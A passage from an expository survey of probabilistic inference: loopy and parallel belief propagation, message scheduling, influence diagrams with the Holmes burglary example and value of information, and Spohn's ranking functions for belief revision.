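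Physicists use the same messages to compute properties of quantum systems, with tables that may contain complex numbers. In *Belief Propagation and Tensor Network Expansions for Many-Body Quantum Systems*, Midha, Sommers and colleagues (2026) write the exact total as the value from the messages plus a contribution from every set of loops, like 132.4 + 11.6 in the triangle. They assume that a loop's contribution shrinks exponentially with its length, fast enough to outweigh the growing number of longer loops. Under this assumption, they prove that adding corrections for larger and larger clusters of loops reduces the relative error in local quantities exponentially.

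They also prove that the assumption implies that correlations between distant parts of the system decay exponentially. Correlations decay more slowly at a critical point, where a system changes phase, so the assumption fails there. The corrections also depend on starting from a suitable fixed point. Midha and colleagues give examples where the loop contributions shrink fast enough only around an unstable fixed point, which ordinary message passing tends to move away from, as it moves away from 0.5 in the matching fences example.

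### Spotting trouble

Oscillation is the easiest problem to notice. Murphy and colleagues could soon tell networks that settled from those that didn't, so they suggest running the method for a few rounds to see whether it suits a given network. Slow settling is also a warning, since Weiss found in simulations of single loops with three-valued variables that errors were large when the messages settled slowly.

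A user should also start the messages from several random points. The matching fences look fine from a flat start, but random starts give 0.947 in some runs and 0.053 in others. Even if all the runs agree, the answer may be wrong, since the triangle gives the same wrong value, 0.798, from every start.

The user needs exact answers to find an error of that kind. These can come from a piece of the network small enough to solve with a join tree, or from cases with little evidence. If the loopy beliefs are consistently further from 0.5 than the exact ones, the same evidence is probably being counted repeatedly as messages go round the loops. The small test should keep the real network's probabilities as well as its structure, because message passing converged every time on toyQMR with random priors but oscillated on QMR-DT.

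## Running the updates in parallel

Pearl gave each variable its own processor so that all of them could work at once. On a tree, the rules and the answers stay the same, and only the computing time changes. A single processor computes the messages one after another, so its time grows with the number of variables. Pearl showed in 1982 that with one processor per variable, the time depends only on the length of the longest path in the tree.

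His token game, in which white tokens represent lambda messages and black tokens represent pi messages, shows why. Suppose a tree has a root, two children and four leaves, and evidence arrives at one leaf under each child.

1. Each observed leaf puts a white token on the link to its parent.
2. Each parent picks up its token. It puts a white token on the link to the root and a black one on the link to its other leaf.
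3. The root picks up both white tokens and puts a black one on each of its two links.
4. Each parent picks up the black token from the root and puts a black one on the links to both of its leaves.

The leaves absorb the last tokens, and the tree is at rest again. The process takes four rounds because the longest path between two leaves has four links.

Each node does little work per round, however many other variables the tree has. For a node with n values and m children, Pearl counted n² + mn + 2n stored numbers and 2n² + mn + 2n multiplications per update. The stored numbers are the n² entries of the node's table, a message of n numbers from each child, and the lists λ and π. Most of the multiplications come from using the table twice, once to compute π and once to compute the message to the parent. In the murder trial, the variable for the last holder of the weapon has three values and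 one child, the fingerprint report, so its processor stores 18 numbers and does 27 multiplications per update.

Pearl pointed out that because the processors can work in any order, a leaf can accept a new observation as soon as it has sent the previous one. The tree can therefore track a changing situation without waiting for each update to finish.

### Why long chains gain so little

A balanced binary tree with ten levels has 1,023 variables and 1,022 links. A full update takes 2,044 messages, one in each direction on every link. The longest path has 18 links, so with a processor for every variable the update takes 18 rounds. This is about 114 times as fast as computing the messages one by one.

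A chain of 1,000 variables needs almost the same number of messages, 1,998, but its longest path has 999 links. A thousand processors therefore take 999 rounds and are only twice as fast as one. At any given moment, most of them have nothing useful to do while they wait for messages from the ends of the chain.

Pennock (2013), in *Logarithmic Time Parallel Bayesian Inference*, avoids this by shortening the chain. At the start, each processor holds a table that relates its variable to the one before it. In the first step, every processor combines its table with the parent variable's table and sums out the parent, which gives a table relating its variable to its grandparent. The second step relates each variable to the one four places back, and the third to the one eight places back.

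Suppose each variable in the chain has two values and matches its parent with probability 0.9. After one step, each processor has computed the probability that its variable matches its grandparent, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two steps, it has computed the probability that the variable matches the one four places back, which is 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.70. The first variable's probabilities are known from the start, and the number of variables with known probabilities doubles at every step, so ten steps are enough for the whole chain.

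The parallel method takes less time but does more work in total. An ordinary pass down the chain computes 999 messages, while the ten parallel steps involve 8,977 updates. Most of these updates also require more computation, because combining two tables takes n³ multiplications, while sending a message through one table takes only n².

In a polytree, a variable with several parents can't skip back to its grandparents in the same way, because its table would grow exponentially. Pennock alternates two operations instead. Each variable first sums out any parents that are roots, whose probabilities are already known. Then each variable with exactly one parent replaces that parent with its own grandparents. Each round at least halves the number of a variable's unfinished ancestors, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the size of the network. This is a form of tree contraction,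 a standard technique in parallel computing.

Evidence is harder to handle because Pennock's algorithm takes one observation at a time. For each one, it makes the observed variable the root by applying Bayes' rule to every link that points the wrong way, fixes the variable's value, and recomputes all the marginals. With 100 observations in the chain of 1,000, this takes at least 1,000 steps, so it is no faster than ordinary message passing, which handles all the observations together in 999 rounds. On a chain, one could avoid this by multiplying each observation's likelihoods into its table before combining the tables.

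The method also works on join trees, but each step may then have to combine three groups of variables. If each group has four yes-or-no variables, a step can take 2¹² = 4,096 operations, compared with about 16 for an ordinary message. Pennock proposes reducing this number by working with only the variables that neighbouring groups share. The analysis assumes that all processors can read the same memory at the same time, and Pennock had not yet implemented the algorithm. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, exact updating on graphs of large treewidth still takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the number of processors grows polynomially with the network.

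### Choosing the order of the messages

If there are fewer processors than variables, the order of the messages matters, because some orders produce many messages that later ones replace. This happens even in the small token game. In the second round, each unobserved leaf gets a message that lacks the evidence from the other side of the tree, and another message replaces it two rounds later.

Díez and Mira avoid this with a rule that each node can follow on its own. A node waiting for messages from two or more neighbours sends nothing. When only one neighbour's message is missing, the node sends a message to that neighbour. Once the missing message arrives, the node sends messages to all its other neighbours. This produces the two ordered passes, inwards and outwards, without a supervisor, and every message is final when it is sent. Díez and Mira think premature messages matter little if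 each variable has its own hardware processor, but may waste a lot of processing time if many variables have to share a few processors.

Another schedule sends out a separate wave of messages for each observation. If the tree is already up to date, a single observation changes only the messages that point away from it, one per link. The following table compares how many messages each schedule computes.

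| Schedule | Chain of 1,000 | Balanced tree of 1,023 |
|---|---|---|
| All messages in every round | 1,996,002 | 36,792 |
| Two ordered passes | 1,998 | 2,044 |
| One wave per observation | 999 for each | 1,022 for each |

A wave of updates after each observation works well for Holmes, who learns one thing at a time. When three or more observations arrive at once, the two passes take less computation.

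In a graph with loops, no update order makes every message final the first time it is computed, and the order can determine whether the messages settle. When each of the four households round the pond wants its fence to differ from all the others, updating all the messages together makes the beliefs flip between 0.947 and 0.053. If the houses take turns, each using the latest messages from the others, the beliefs settle at the correct 0.5, because the first house to switch to green gives the next one a reason to stay white.

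*Residual Belief Propagation* (Elidan, McGraw and Koller, 2012) always updates the message that would change most. The size of this change is called the residual. A message that would barely change would have little effect on its receiver, so the computer's time is better used on other messages. The program keeps the messages in a queue ordered by residual, and after each update it recomputes only the residuals that depend on the new message.

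They also proved that if updating all messages at once is guaranteed to shrink the largest error by some fixed factor in every round, then any schedule that keeps returning to every message reaches the same final values. Under the same condition, updating messages one by one in a fixed order has a guaranteed speed at least as high as updating them all at once. The result doesn't cover hard graphs, where no such guarantee exists, and only experiments support following the largest change there.

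Elidan and colleagues tried eight networks for predicting which proteins interact, each with about 30,000 unknown variables. Updating all at once, updating in order of arrival and using a schedule based on spanning trees all failed to settle in any of them, even with ten times as much running time. When they made the largest change first, the updates settled in seven networks within four to seven minutes. On small grids where they could compute exact answers, this schedule was about as accurate as updating in order of arrival whenever both settled. Even a good schedule doesn't remove double counting.

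### Measured gains on many cores

Processors can compute messages for groups on separate branches of a join tree at the same time, but some will sit idle if one group is much bigger than the rest. Several processors can also share the entries of one large table, though this wastes time on coordination if the tables are small. Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Parallel Exact Inference on Bayesian Networks*, combined the two methods by pooling all the table entries in one layer of the tree and dividing them among the processors.

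They ran 2,000 cases on each of six networks, with a fifth of the variables observed, on a machine with two 26-core processors. These are the times for five of the networks, in seconds.

| Network | Their program on one thread | Their parallel program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hailfinder | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Pathfinder | 68.9 | 11.1 | 6.2 |
| Diabetes | 6,944 | 559 | 12.4 |
| Pigs | 3,729 | 222 | 16.8 |
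| Munin4 | 34,198 | 3,021 | 11.3 |

The measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline. The parallel version was 85 times as fast on Munin4 as UnBBayes, an older program that took almost three days. Better single-threaded code accounts for a factor of 7.6, and running it in parallel for only 11.3. Larger tables can keep more processors busy. *Data Parallelism for Belief Propagation in Factor Graphs* reports a 29-fold speedup on a 32-core machine, close to the maximum, using graphs chosen for their large tables.

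Largest-change-first is hard to run in parallel because all the processors have to use the same queue. Aksenov, Alistarh and Korhonen (2020), in *Relaxed Scheduling for Scalable Belief Propagation*, replace the single queue with many. Each free thread picks two queues at random and takes the more urgent of their top messages. This message may not be the most urgent overall, but it is usually among the most urgent, and the threads rarely have to wait for one another.

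They ran several schedules with 70 threads on a 72-core machine and compared each with a single thread using a strict queue, which took between 1.3 and 4.6 minutes. A gain below 1 means that 70 threads were slower than one.

| Graph | All at once | Strict queue | Relaxed queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary tree, 10 million variables | 2.5 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| Ising grid, 1,000 by 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 6.7 |
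| Potts grid, 1,000 by 1,000 | did not settle | 0.62 | 7.5 |
| Parity-check code, size 300,000 | 17.7 | 1.2 | 13.4 |

On the tree and the Ising grid, updating all at once took more than 45 times as many updates as the single thread, which cancelled most of the benefit of the extra cores. The relaxed queues needed at most 7% more updates. In the parity-check code, evidence only has to travel a short distance, so few of the simultaneous updates are wasted.

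The relaxed queues did even better on the grids with larger tasks, in which a thread picks a node, builds a small tree around it, and passes messages in to the node and back out. This raised the gains to 14 on the Ising grid and 15 on the Potts grid. The idea comes from *Residual Splash for Optimally Parallelizing Belief Propagation* (2009), which found the fully simultaneous schedule highly inefficient. In *Distributed Parallel Inference on Large Factor Graphs*, Gonzalez extended it to a cluster of 120 processors and reported gains at least proportional to the number of processors. The gains can be more than proportional because each added machine also adds memory.

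Aksenov and colleagues proved that on a long chain, where only one message at a time may be worth sending, the relaxed queues can waste so many updates that extra threads bring almost no gain. They also found that some strict schedules never converged when run on one thread but did on two or more. They suspect that a strict order can keep the messages cycling and that a little randomness helps break the cycle.

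Graphics processors have thousands of small cores, which suits simultaneous updates better than ordered ones. In *GPU-Accelerated Belief Propagation for Program Analysis*, Feng and Zhang (2025) wanted to keep a prescribed order without giving up all the parallelism. Their program goes through the messages in that order and collects them in a group until it reaches one that depends on a new value from the group, then starts the next group. The processor computes all the messages in a group at the same time. In their example, ten messages that would otherwise take ten steps form three groups.

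They tested it on two tools for finding errors in software. One tool estimates which parts of a program are faulty, using graphs with 258,000 variables on average. Simultaneous updates work well there, and an RTX 4090 graphics card was 17 times as fast as a single thread on an ordinary processor. The other tool ranks warnings about possible bugs and needs ordered updates. For that tool, the card was only 2.8 times as fast on average, and it was slightly slower on a graph with 696 variables. The gains would probably have been smaller against a program using all the processor's cores.

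Simultaneous updates would have kept the card busier on the second tool, but the messages on its graphs rarely converge, and the rankings were much worse. With simultaneous updates, a user checking the warnings for a program called ftp in ranked order would have had to look at 430 of them to find every real bug, compared with 95 with ordered updates.

### Parallel updating and human thought

Pearl also thought his scheme was "a reasonable model of neural nets" for tasks such as reading, partly because people do them so fast. The timing is plausible if the paths are short. If one exchange of messages took a hundredth of a second, the balanced tree would settle in less than a fifth of a second, although the chain of 1,000 would take ten seconds. But speed is evidence only that the brain does many things at once, and it doesn't favour Pearl's messages over any other parallel method.

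He also suggested that people judge the conditional probabilities on the links better than other probabilities because those on the links stay fixed while beliefs change. A simpler explanation is that people often see a cause together with its effect and so get more practice at judging how the two are related.

The rule against double counting is hard to reconcile with what we know about neurons. It requires a different message for each neighbour, whereas a neuron generally sends the same signal down all the branches of its output fibre. Pearl's 1982 version, which uses division, comes closer, but each child then has to store the last message it sent. Without the division, a brain would count its own conclusions as new evidence.

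Such a brain would become more confident the longer it thought about the same evidence. To test for this, an experiment would have to hold the evidence fixed and rule out mistakes about where it came from. Overconfidence alone would not show that this happens, since people might be treating two neighbours' reports of one alarm as independent.

In the network, the phone call makes a burglary and an earthquake more probable at the same time, but Holmes doesn't think of an earthquake until later. His thoughts come one after another, and an explanation doesn't affect his beliefs until it occurs to him. Pearl's scheme is therefore more plausible as a model of recognising a word on a page than of this kind of deliberate reasoning.

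## Using the updated beliefs to choose an action

Holmes needs the probability of a burglary, P(b), to decide whether to go home. Suppose he loses 1 unit by making the trip, which prevents any loss from a burglary, and 20 units by staying at work during a burglary. Staying then has an expected loss of 20 × P(b), so he should go home if P(b) is above 1/20, or 0.05.

| Evidence | Probability of a burglary | Expected cost of staying | Cost of going | Better choice |
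|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.20 | 1 | stay |
| Call | 0.7514 | 15.03 | 1 | go |
| Call and report | 0.0121 | 0.24 | 1 | stay |

For this decision, he only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.05. When looting could follow an earthquake, loopy propagation gave 0.117 instead of the exact 0.110. Both are above 0.05, so he should go home in either case.

### Decisions and values as nodes

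The full form of Howard and Matheson's influence diagram represents the choice as well as the beliefs. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy report in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* that analysts at Stanford Research Institute first used such diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. The analysts wanted to find out whether the US Defense Intelligence Agency should spend more on intelligence there.

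Chance nodes represent uncertain variables, as in a Bayesian network. A decision node lists the available actions, and a value node specifies how good or bad each outcome is. An arrow into a chance node shows probabilistic dependence, and an arrow into the value node shows what the value depends on. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker will know that variable when making the choice.

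Holmes's diagram adds two nodes to his network. The decision node, "go or stay", has arrows from the call and the radio report but not from the alarm, because he can't hear it from work. The value node has arrows from the decision and the burglary. If he had several decisions to make, they would come in a fixed order, and we would assume that at each one he remembers his earlier choices and everything he knew when he made them ("no forgetting").

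The decision tree, an older tool, shows every possible scenario as a separate path. *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) compares it with the influence diagram on a medical problem. A disease causes a pathological state, which causes a symptom. A physician sees only whether the patient has the symptom, and then decides whether to treat. The problem has four two-valued variables, so the tree has 16 paths. With 50 such variables, the tree would have about 10¹⁵ paths, while the influence diagram would have 50 nodes and a value node.

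The tree's variables also have to appear in the order in which the physician learns them, so it requires the probability of the disease given the symptom. Experts can more easily supply the probability of the symptom given the disease, and someone has to convert these numbers before drawing the tree.

Decision trees work better than influence diagrams when earlier choices determine which variables are relevant. Bielza and colleagues describe a power company that can build an advanced reactor, a conventional one or none, and can first test the advanced design. A decision tree can leave out the test result when there is no test, so it needs only 21 scenarios. A standard influence diagram includes every variable in every scenario, with "no result" as an extra value, and expands into a tree with 144 scenarios.

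### Removing nodes and reversing arrows

At first, analysts drew an influence diagram and then converted it to a decision tree to solve it. Ross Shachter's 1986 paper *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* gave an algorithm that works on the diagram itself. It removes one node at a time until only the value node remains, using four operations:

- If a chance or decision node has no children, delete it.
- If a chance node's only child is the value node, average the values over the chance node's probabilities and delete it.
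- If a chance node has other children, first reverse the arrows to them with Bayes' rule. The two nodes at the ends of a reversed arrow inherit each other's parents.
- If a decision's only child is the value node, and the decision-maker knows everything else the value depends on, record the best action in each case and delete the decision.

An arrow can be reversed only if no other directed path joins its two ends, because otherwise reversing it would create a cycle. *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (2013) proves that, when removing a chance node, the arrows can always be reversed in an order that creates no cycles.

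In Shenoy's example, 10% of patients have the disease. The pathological state occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it. The symptom occurs in 70% of patients with the state and 20% of those without it. The physician values the outcomes as follows.

| | State and disease | State only | Disease only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Don't treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

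The algorithm then takes six steps.

1. Reverse the arrow from disease to state. The state now has probability 0.215, and the disease has probability 0.372 if the state is present and 0.025 if it is absent.
2. Remove the disease by averaging. For example, treating a patient who has the state is worth 0.372 × 10 + 0.628 × 6 = 7.49.
3. Reverse the arrow from state to symptom. The symptom has probability 0.3075, and the state has probability 0.489 with the symptom and 0.093 without it.
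4. Remove the state by averaging. If the patient has the symptom, treatment is worth 5.76 and no treatment 5.60. Otherwise they are worth 4.42 and 8.98.
5. Remove the decision by taking the larger value in each case. The best policy is to treat patients who have the symptom and no others.
6. Remove the symptom by averaging. The policy is worth 0.3075 × 5.76 + 0.6925 × 8.98 = 7.99.

Shenoy counts 49 arithmetic operations for this method and 59 for the decision tree. The method needs fewer because it applies Bayes' rule locally, to two variables at a time. Some of its 49 operations are unnecessary, because it divides by numbers that it later multiplies back in.

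### Turning a choice into a question about belief

We can also solve an influence diagram with a program that only updates beliefs. Cooper (2013), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, which first appeared in 1988, replaces the value node with a yes-or-no chance node V. The probability of "yes" is the value of the outcome, rescaled to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best:

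P(V = yes) = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Holmes's values are −1 for going, −20 for staying during a burglary and 0 for staying when there is none. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they become 0.95, 0 and 1. The decision also becomes a chance node. Its prior probabilities don't matter, because the program sets the node to each action in turn, calculates the probability of "yes" and picks the action with the highest probability.

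After the call, this probability is 0.95 for going and 1 − 0.751 = 0.249 for staying, so Holmes goes. After the radio report, it is still 0.95 for going but rises to 0.988 for staying, so he stays. Multiplying these probabilities by 20 and subtracting 20 gives back the original values, so 0.95 becomes −1, the value of going.

Pearl's messages can do this calculation because V is an effect with two parents, the decision and the burglary. If we enter "yes" as an observation at V after the call, V sends the decision the lambda message (0.95, 0.249). Shachter and Peot (2013), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, use this shortcut. They give all actions equal prior probabilities, treat the best outcome as observed, and choose whichever action is then most probable. After the call, going has probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.249) = 0.79. This ratio doesn't measure how sure Holmes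 should be that going is right.

The pretended observation also makes V send a message to the burglary node. This lowers the probability of a burglary from 0.751 to 0.60, as if wanting a good outcome were evidence that no burglar had come. Holmes should therefore read off his beliefs before entering the pretended observation.

Cooper's method can use any updating algorithm, including approximate ones. If an algorithm gives upper and lower bounds that narrow over time, it can stop as soon as the lower bound for one action exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. After the call, Holmes can leave as soon as he knows that the probability of a burglary is above 0.05.

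### What the radio is worth

Suppose Holmes has taken the call at work and can switch on a radio before deciding. Based on the earlier figures, the probability that he will hear an earthquake report is 0.068.

| Radio | Probability | Probability of a burglary | Best choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake report | 0.068 | 0.0121 | stay | 0.242 |
| No report | 0.932 | 0.805 | go | 1 |

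His expected cost with the radio is 0.068 × 0.242 + 0.932 × 1 = 0.949. Without it, he would go home at a cost of 1. The radio is therefore worth 0.051, and he should listen only if doing so costs him less than that, about a twentieth of the cost of the trip.

In the diagram, this is the difference in value with and without the arrow from the report to the decision. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, points out that a free observation can't make the decision-maker worse off, because she can always ignore it. He also uses an imaginary clairvoyant to set an upper limit on the value of any information about a variable. A clairvoyant who told Holmes whether there had been an earthquake would be worth 0.059, so the radio provides most of what he could gain from learning about earthquakes. A clairvoyant who told him whether there was a burglary would be worth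 0.249, since he could then go home only when he needed to.

Information has no value if it can't change the decision. Before the call, an earthquake report would leave the probability of a burglary at 0.01, so listening to the radio would have no value. It would also have no value after the call if a burglary cost 90 instead of 20. The report would lower the probability from 0.751 to 0.0121, but that is still above the new threshold of 1/90, or 0.0111, so Holmes would go home anyway.

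### Why planning costs more than updating

The radio example also shows why decisions are harder to compute than beliefs: the order of averaging and choosing matters. If we average over the two possible broadcasts first and then choose the best action, the expected cost is 1. If we choose the best action for each broadcast and then average, it is 0.949. The difference is the value of the information.

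Plain updating uses only sums, so a program can sum out the variables in whatever order keeps the tables small. *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (2013) explains that a decision problem mixes sums with maxima (or minima, for losses), and that in general the order of a sum and a maximum can't be swapped. The program has to sum out everything the decision-maker won't know when she acts, then choose the action, then sum over what she will have observed.

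This restriction can make the tables much larger. Suppose a disease has 20 yes-or-no symptoms that are independent given the disease. The graph is a tree, so when we update beliefs we can eliminate the symptoms one at a time with tables of four entries. A physician who wants a treatment policy for every combination of symptoms has to sum out the disease first, which links all the symptoms. With two possible treatments, the resulting table has 2²¹ entries, or about two million. *From influence diagrams to multi-operator cluster DAGs* (2012) measures this growth by *constrained induced width*, the size of the largest group of variables under the best order that respects the restriction.

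If all 20 of the patient's results are in, the physician needs the answer for only that combination, and ordinary message passing gives it quickly. The extra computation comes from planning for observations she hasn't yet made. She can't always avoid this planning, because the value of a test now may depend on what she would do after each result.

### Letting the decision-maker forget

The no-forgetting assumption makes planning harder still. Suppose the physician chooses between two drugs every week for 20 weeks, each time after a yes-or-no test. By the last week, she has seen 20 test results and made 19 earlier choices, so a full policy for that week has to cover 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion. If she uses only the last two results and the last drug, the policy has to cover only eight combinations.

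Limited-memory influence diagrams, which Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson introduced, allow this. In these diagrams, an arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker will use that variable, and any variable without an arrow into the decision counts as forgotten. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013) explains that the modeller can accept a somewhat worse policy in return for less computation. The diagrams can also represent a team whose members don't know all of one another's decisions.

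A decision maker can sometimes forget an observation without choosing any worse. If Holmes had felt the earthquake himself, for example, he would learn nothing more about the burglary from the radio report, so he could ignore it. *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) describes how a program can use only the structure of the diagram to find and remove the arrows for such unnecessary observations, before doing any arithmetic.

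A smaller policy may still be hard to find. With perfect memory, we can solve the last decision first, treat its policy as fixed and work backwards. If the decision-maker has forgotten an earlier choice, the best rule for that choice and the best rule for the last decision may depend on each other. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013) calls a diagram "soluble" if the decisions can be solved one at a time, and proves that every ordinary influence diagram becomes soluble when we draw all the remembered information as arrows. For limited-memory diagrams in general, *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) proves that finding the best policy is NP-complete even in singly connected graphs whose variables have at most three values. Updating beliefs on such graphs is easy if no variable has too many parents.

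### Observing an action and choosing it

Suppose Holmes always follows his rule, going home only if his neighbour phones and the radio doesn't report an earthquake. If a colleague who knows the rule sees him leave, she infers that the neighbour phoned, and her probability of a burglary rises from 0.01 to 0.805. If she sees him stay, it falls to 0.0019. His action is evidence about the burglary because it depends on what he has heard.

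However, his choice does not affect whether a burglar is in the house. A program with only records of his actions and of burglaries might treat these two probabilities as effects of his choice. It would then calculate the cost of staying as 20 × 0.0019 = 0.04 and recommend that he always stay. If he did, his average daily cost would rise from 0.048 under his own rule to 0.20, because burglaries would be as common as before and he would never prevent the loss.

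Cooper's method avoids this mistake by deleting the arrows into the decision node before setting it to an action. Holmes enters the call and the radio report directly as evidence, and his action then adds no evidence about their causes. It affects only the variables that the decision's outgoing arrows lead to.

Those arrows therefore have to be causal. Using the inflated numbers from the first burglary table, we saw that a network can give the same updated beliefs whether its arrow runs from burglary to alarm or from alarm to burglary. Suppose Holmes can disconnect the alarm from his office. If the arrow runs from alarm to burglary, the calculated probability of a burglary drops to 0.012 after he disconnects it, which would lead him to disconnect it and stay at work. The correct probability is still 0.10, and he should go home.

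Not every arrow needs a causal reading. When Holmes is only choosing whether to go home, his decision affects his utility but not the burglary, the alarm or the call, so the arrows among those three variables can simply represent independence relations. They need a causal reading once he can act on one of the variables.

A decision can affect a variable even when the two are probabilistically independent. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The probability of winning is 1/2 whether one bets on heads or tails, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning. Yet on any particular toss, changing the bet changes whether one wins. Heckerman and Shachter therefore define causes by what would stay the same whatever the decision-maker did. A set of variables, which may include the decisions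 themselves, causes an outcome if the decisions can change the outcome but can't change it once those variables are held fixed, and if no smaller part of the set meets this condition. By this definition, the bet alone is a cause of winning, even though it doesn't change the probability of winning.

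## Updating ranks instead of probabilities

After the neighbour's call, Holmes gives a burglary a probability of 0.751. But if a colleague asks why he is putting on his coat, he will probably say that someone has broken into his house. People usually state their beliefs without degrees, and Wolfgang Spohn wanted a theory of how such beliefs should change. *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (Spohn, 2013), which dates from 1988, explains why probability theory doesn't already provide one.

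Plain belief can't mean having probability 1, because people give up beliefs and conditioning never lowers a probability of 1. In *On Spohn's Rule for Revision of Beliefs*, Shenoy (1991) gives the example of someone who believes that it is snowing, then looks out of the window and sees that it has stopped.

Suppose instead that belief meant having a probability above some threshold, such as 0.95. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has probability 0.99 of losing, so a person would believe of every ticket that it will lose. But someone who believes A and believes B normally also believes that both are true. From her 100 beliefs, she would conclude that no ticket will win, although she knows that one must.

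To handle new information that conflicts with old beliefs, Spohn recorded how strongly a person disbelieves each possibility, including those she currently rejects. A list of her beliefs is enough when new information fits them, because she can add it to the list. But if Holmes believes that his house is safe and then finds the door broken open, the list doesn't determine which of his beliefs he should give up.

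### Grades of disbelief

A ranking function gives every possibility a whole number that measures how strongly a person disbelieves it. Rank 0 means no disbelief, and at least one possibility must have rank 0. The rank of a proposition A, written κ(A), is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which A is true. Spohn, in *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, compares probabilities to a fight over territory, in which a team's strength is the sum of its members' shares. Ranks are more like a race, in which a team is as good as its best runner.

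A person believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0, and this rank is the strength of her belief. A and "not A" can't both have positive ranks, so she never believes both. If both have rank 0, she has no opinion. If she believes A and believes B, she also believes "A and B". For example, if "not A" has rank 2 and "not B" has rank 3, then "not A or not B" has rank 2, the lower of the two, so she believes "A and B" with strength 2.

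In the lottery, all 100 outcomes should have the same rank because the draw is fair. At least one must have rank 0, so they all do. The person believes that some ticket will win and has no opinion about any particular ticket. These beliefs are consistent, but she can't believe outright that her own ticket will lose, though many ticket-holders would say they do.

The conditional rank of B given A is

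κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

with subtraction in place of the division used for probabilities. Spohn's revision rule takes a proposition A and the strength m with which the person believes it after the evidence. The new rank of a possibility w is

κ(w) − κ(A) if A is true in w

κ(w) − κ(not A) + m if A is false in w

The rule divides the possibilities into those in which A is true and those in which A is false. Within each group, all ranks shift by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. This is the counterpart of Jeffrey's rule for probabilities. The strength m has to be a separate input because it depends on the source of the information. Seeing something usually justifies a firmer belief than hearing about it.

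Huber's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (2009) gives the numbers a meaning. The rank of a proposition is the number of independent, barely reliable sources that would have to assert it before the person stopped disbelieving it. To measure how strongly Franz Huber disbelieves that Madrid is the capital of Spain, one would put him in a busy square there and count how many passers-by had to tell him so. (Real passers-by are more than barely reliable, so this is an idealisation.)

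Huber also proved that a person's beliefs stay consistent and closed under logical consequence, whatever she learns, if and only if her degrees of disbelief, measured this way, obey the laws of ranks and she revises them by the matching rules. This is a good argument for ranks if one already wants beliefs to be closed in this way. Someone who thinks it reasonable to believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose won't accept that requirement.

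### A bird that turns out to be a penguin

Hunter illustrates the revision rule with an unknown object, which may be a penguin, a typical bird or not a bird, and may or may not fly. The observer first learns that it is a bird and then that it is a penguin, each time with strength 1.

| Possibility | At first | After "bird" | After "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin, flies | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Penguin, doesn't fly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
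| Typical bird, flies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Typical bird, doesn't fly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not a bird, flies | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Not a bird, doesn't fly | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At first the observer has no opinion about whether the object flies. "Bird" and "not a bird" both have rank 0, so the first revision only adds 1 to the last two rows. The typical flying bird is then the only possibility with rank 0, so the observer believes the object flies.

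Before the second revision, "penguin" has rank 1, the rank of a penguin that doesn't fly. The revision subtracts 1 from both penguin rows and adds 1 to all the others. The observer now believes that the object doesn't fly, but still believes that typical birds fly, because a typical bird that doesn't fly still ranks one higher than one that does. The strength of the belief that the object is a bird rises from 1 to 2, since penguins are birds.

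The step is also reversible. If the report about the penguin was a mistake, the observer can restore the middle column exactly by applying the rule with the earlier strength of belief, which was 1 for "not a penguin".

Spohn first tried ordering possibilities from most to least plausible, without numbers. One rule he considered moves every possibility that fits the new information ahead of every one that doesn't. If we apply this rule to the middle column, hearing "penguin" puts even the flying penguin ahead of the typical flying bird. An observer who then sees the object fly will conclude that it is a penguin, even if the remark about a penguin was casual.

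His other rule moves only the most plausible of the possibilities that fit the information to the top. Under this rule, the observer stops believing the object is a penguin as soon as it flies and goes back to believing it is a typical bird. The first rule gives the information too much weight, and the second gives it too little. An update by either rule can't be undone, because an ordering alone doesn't record how far apart the possibilities are.

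With ranks, what the observer ends up believing depends on the strengths of the reports. If the observer learns "penguin" with strength 1 and then sees the object fly, a flying penguin and a typical flying bird both end up with rank 0. If the first report has strength 2 instead, the observer still believes the object is a penguin.

### Independence

X and Y are independent given Z if, for all their values,

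κ(x | y, z) = κ(x | z)

Hunter's paper mistakenly has κ(x | y) on the right-hand side, which would mean that X is independent of Z given Y. His networks require the correct condition, which is equivalent to κ(x, y | z) = κ(x | z) + κ(y | z).

Spohn, in *On the Properties of Conditional Independence*, compares the laws of independence for ranks and probabilities. Five laws hold for both without exception:

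- If X is independent of Y, then Y is independent of X.
- Every variable is independent of the empty set of variables.
- If X is independent of Y and Z together, it is independent of Y alone.
- If X is independent of Y and Z together, it is independent of Y given Z.
- If X is independent of Z, and independent of Y given Z, it is independent of Y and Z together.

Each also holds when we add the same further variables to what is known throughout.

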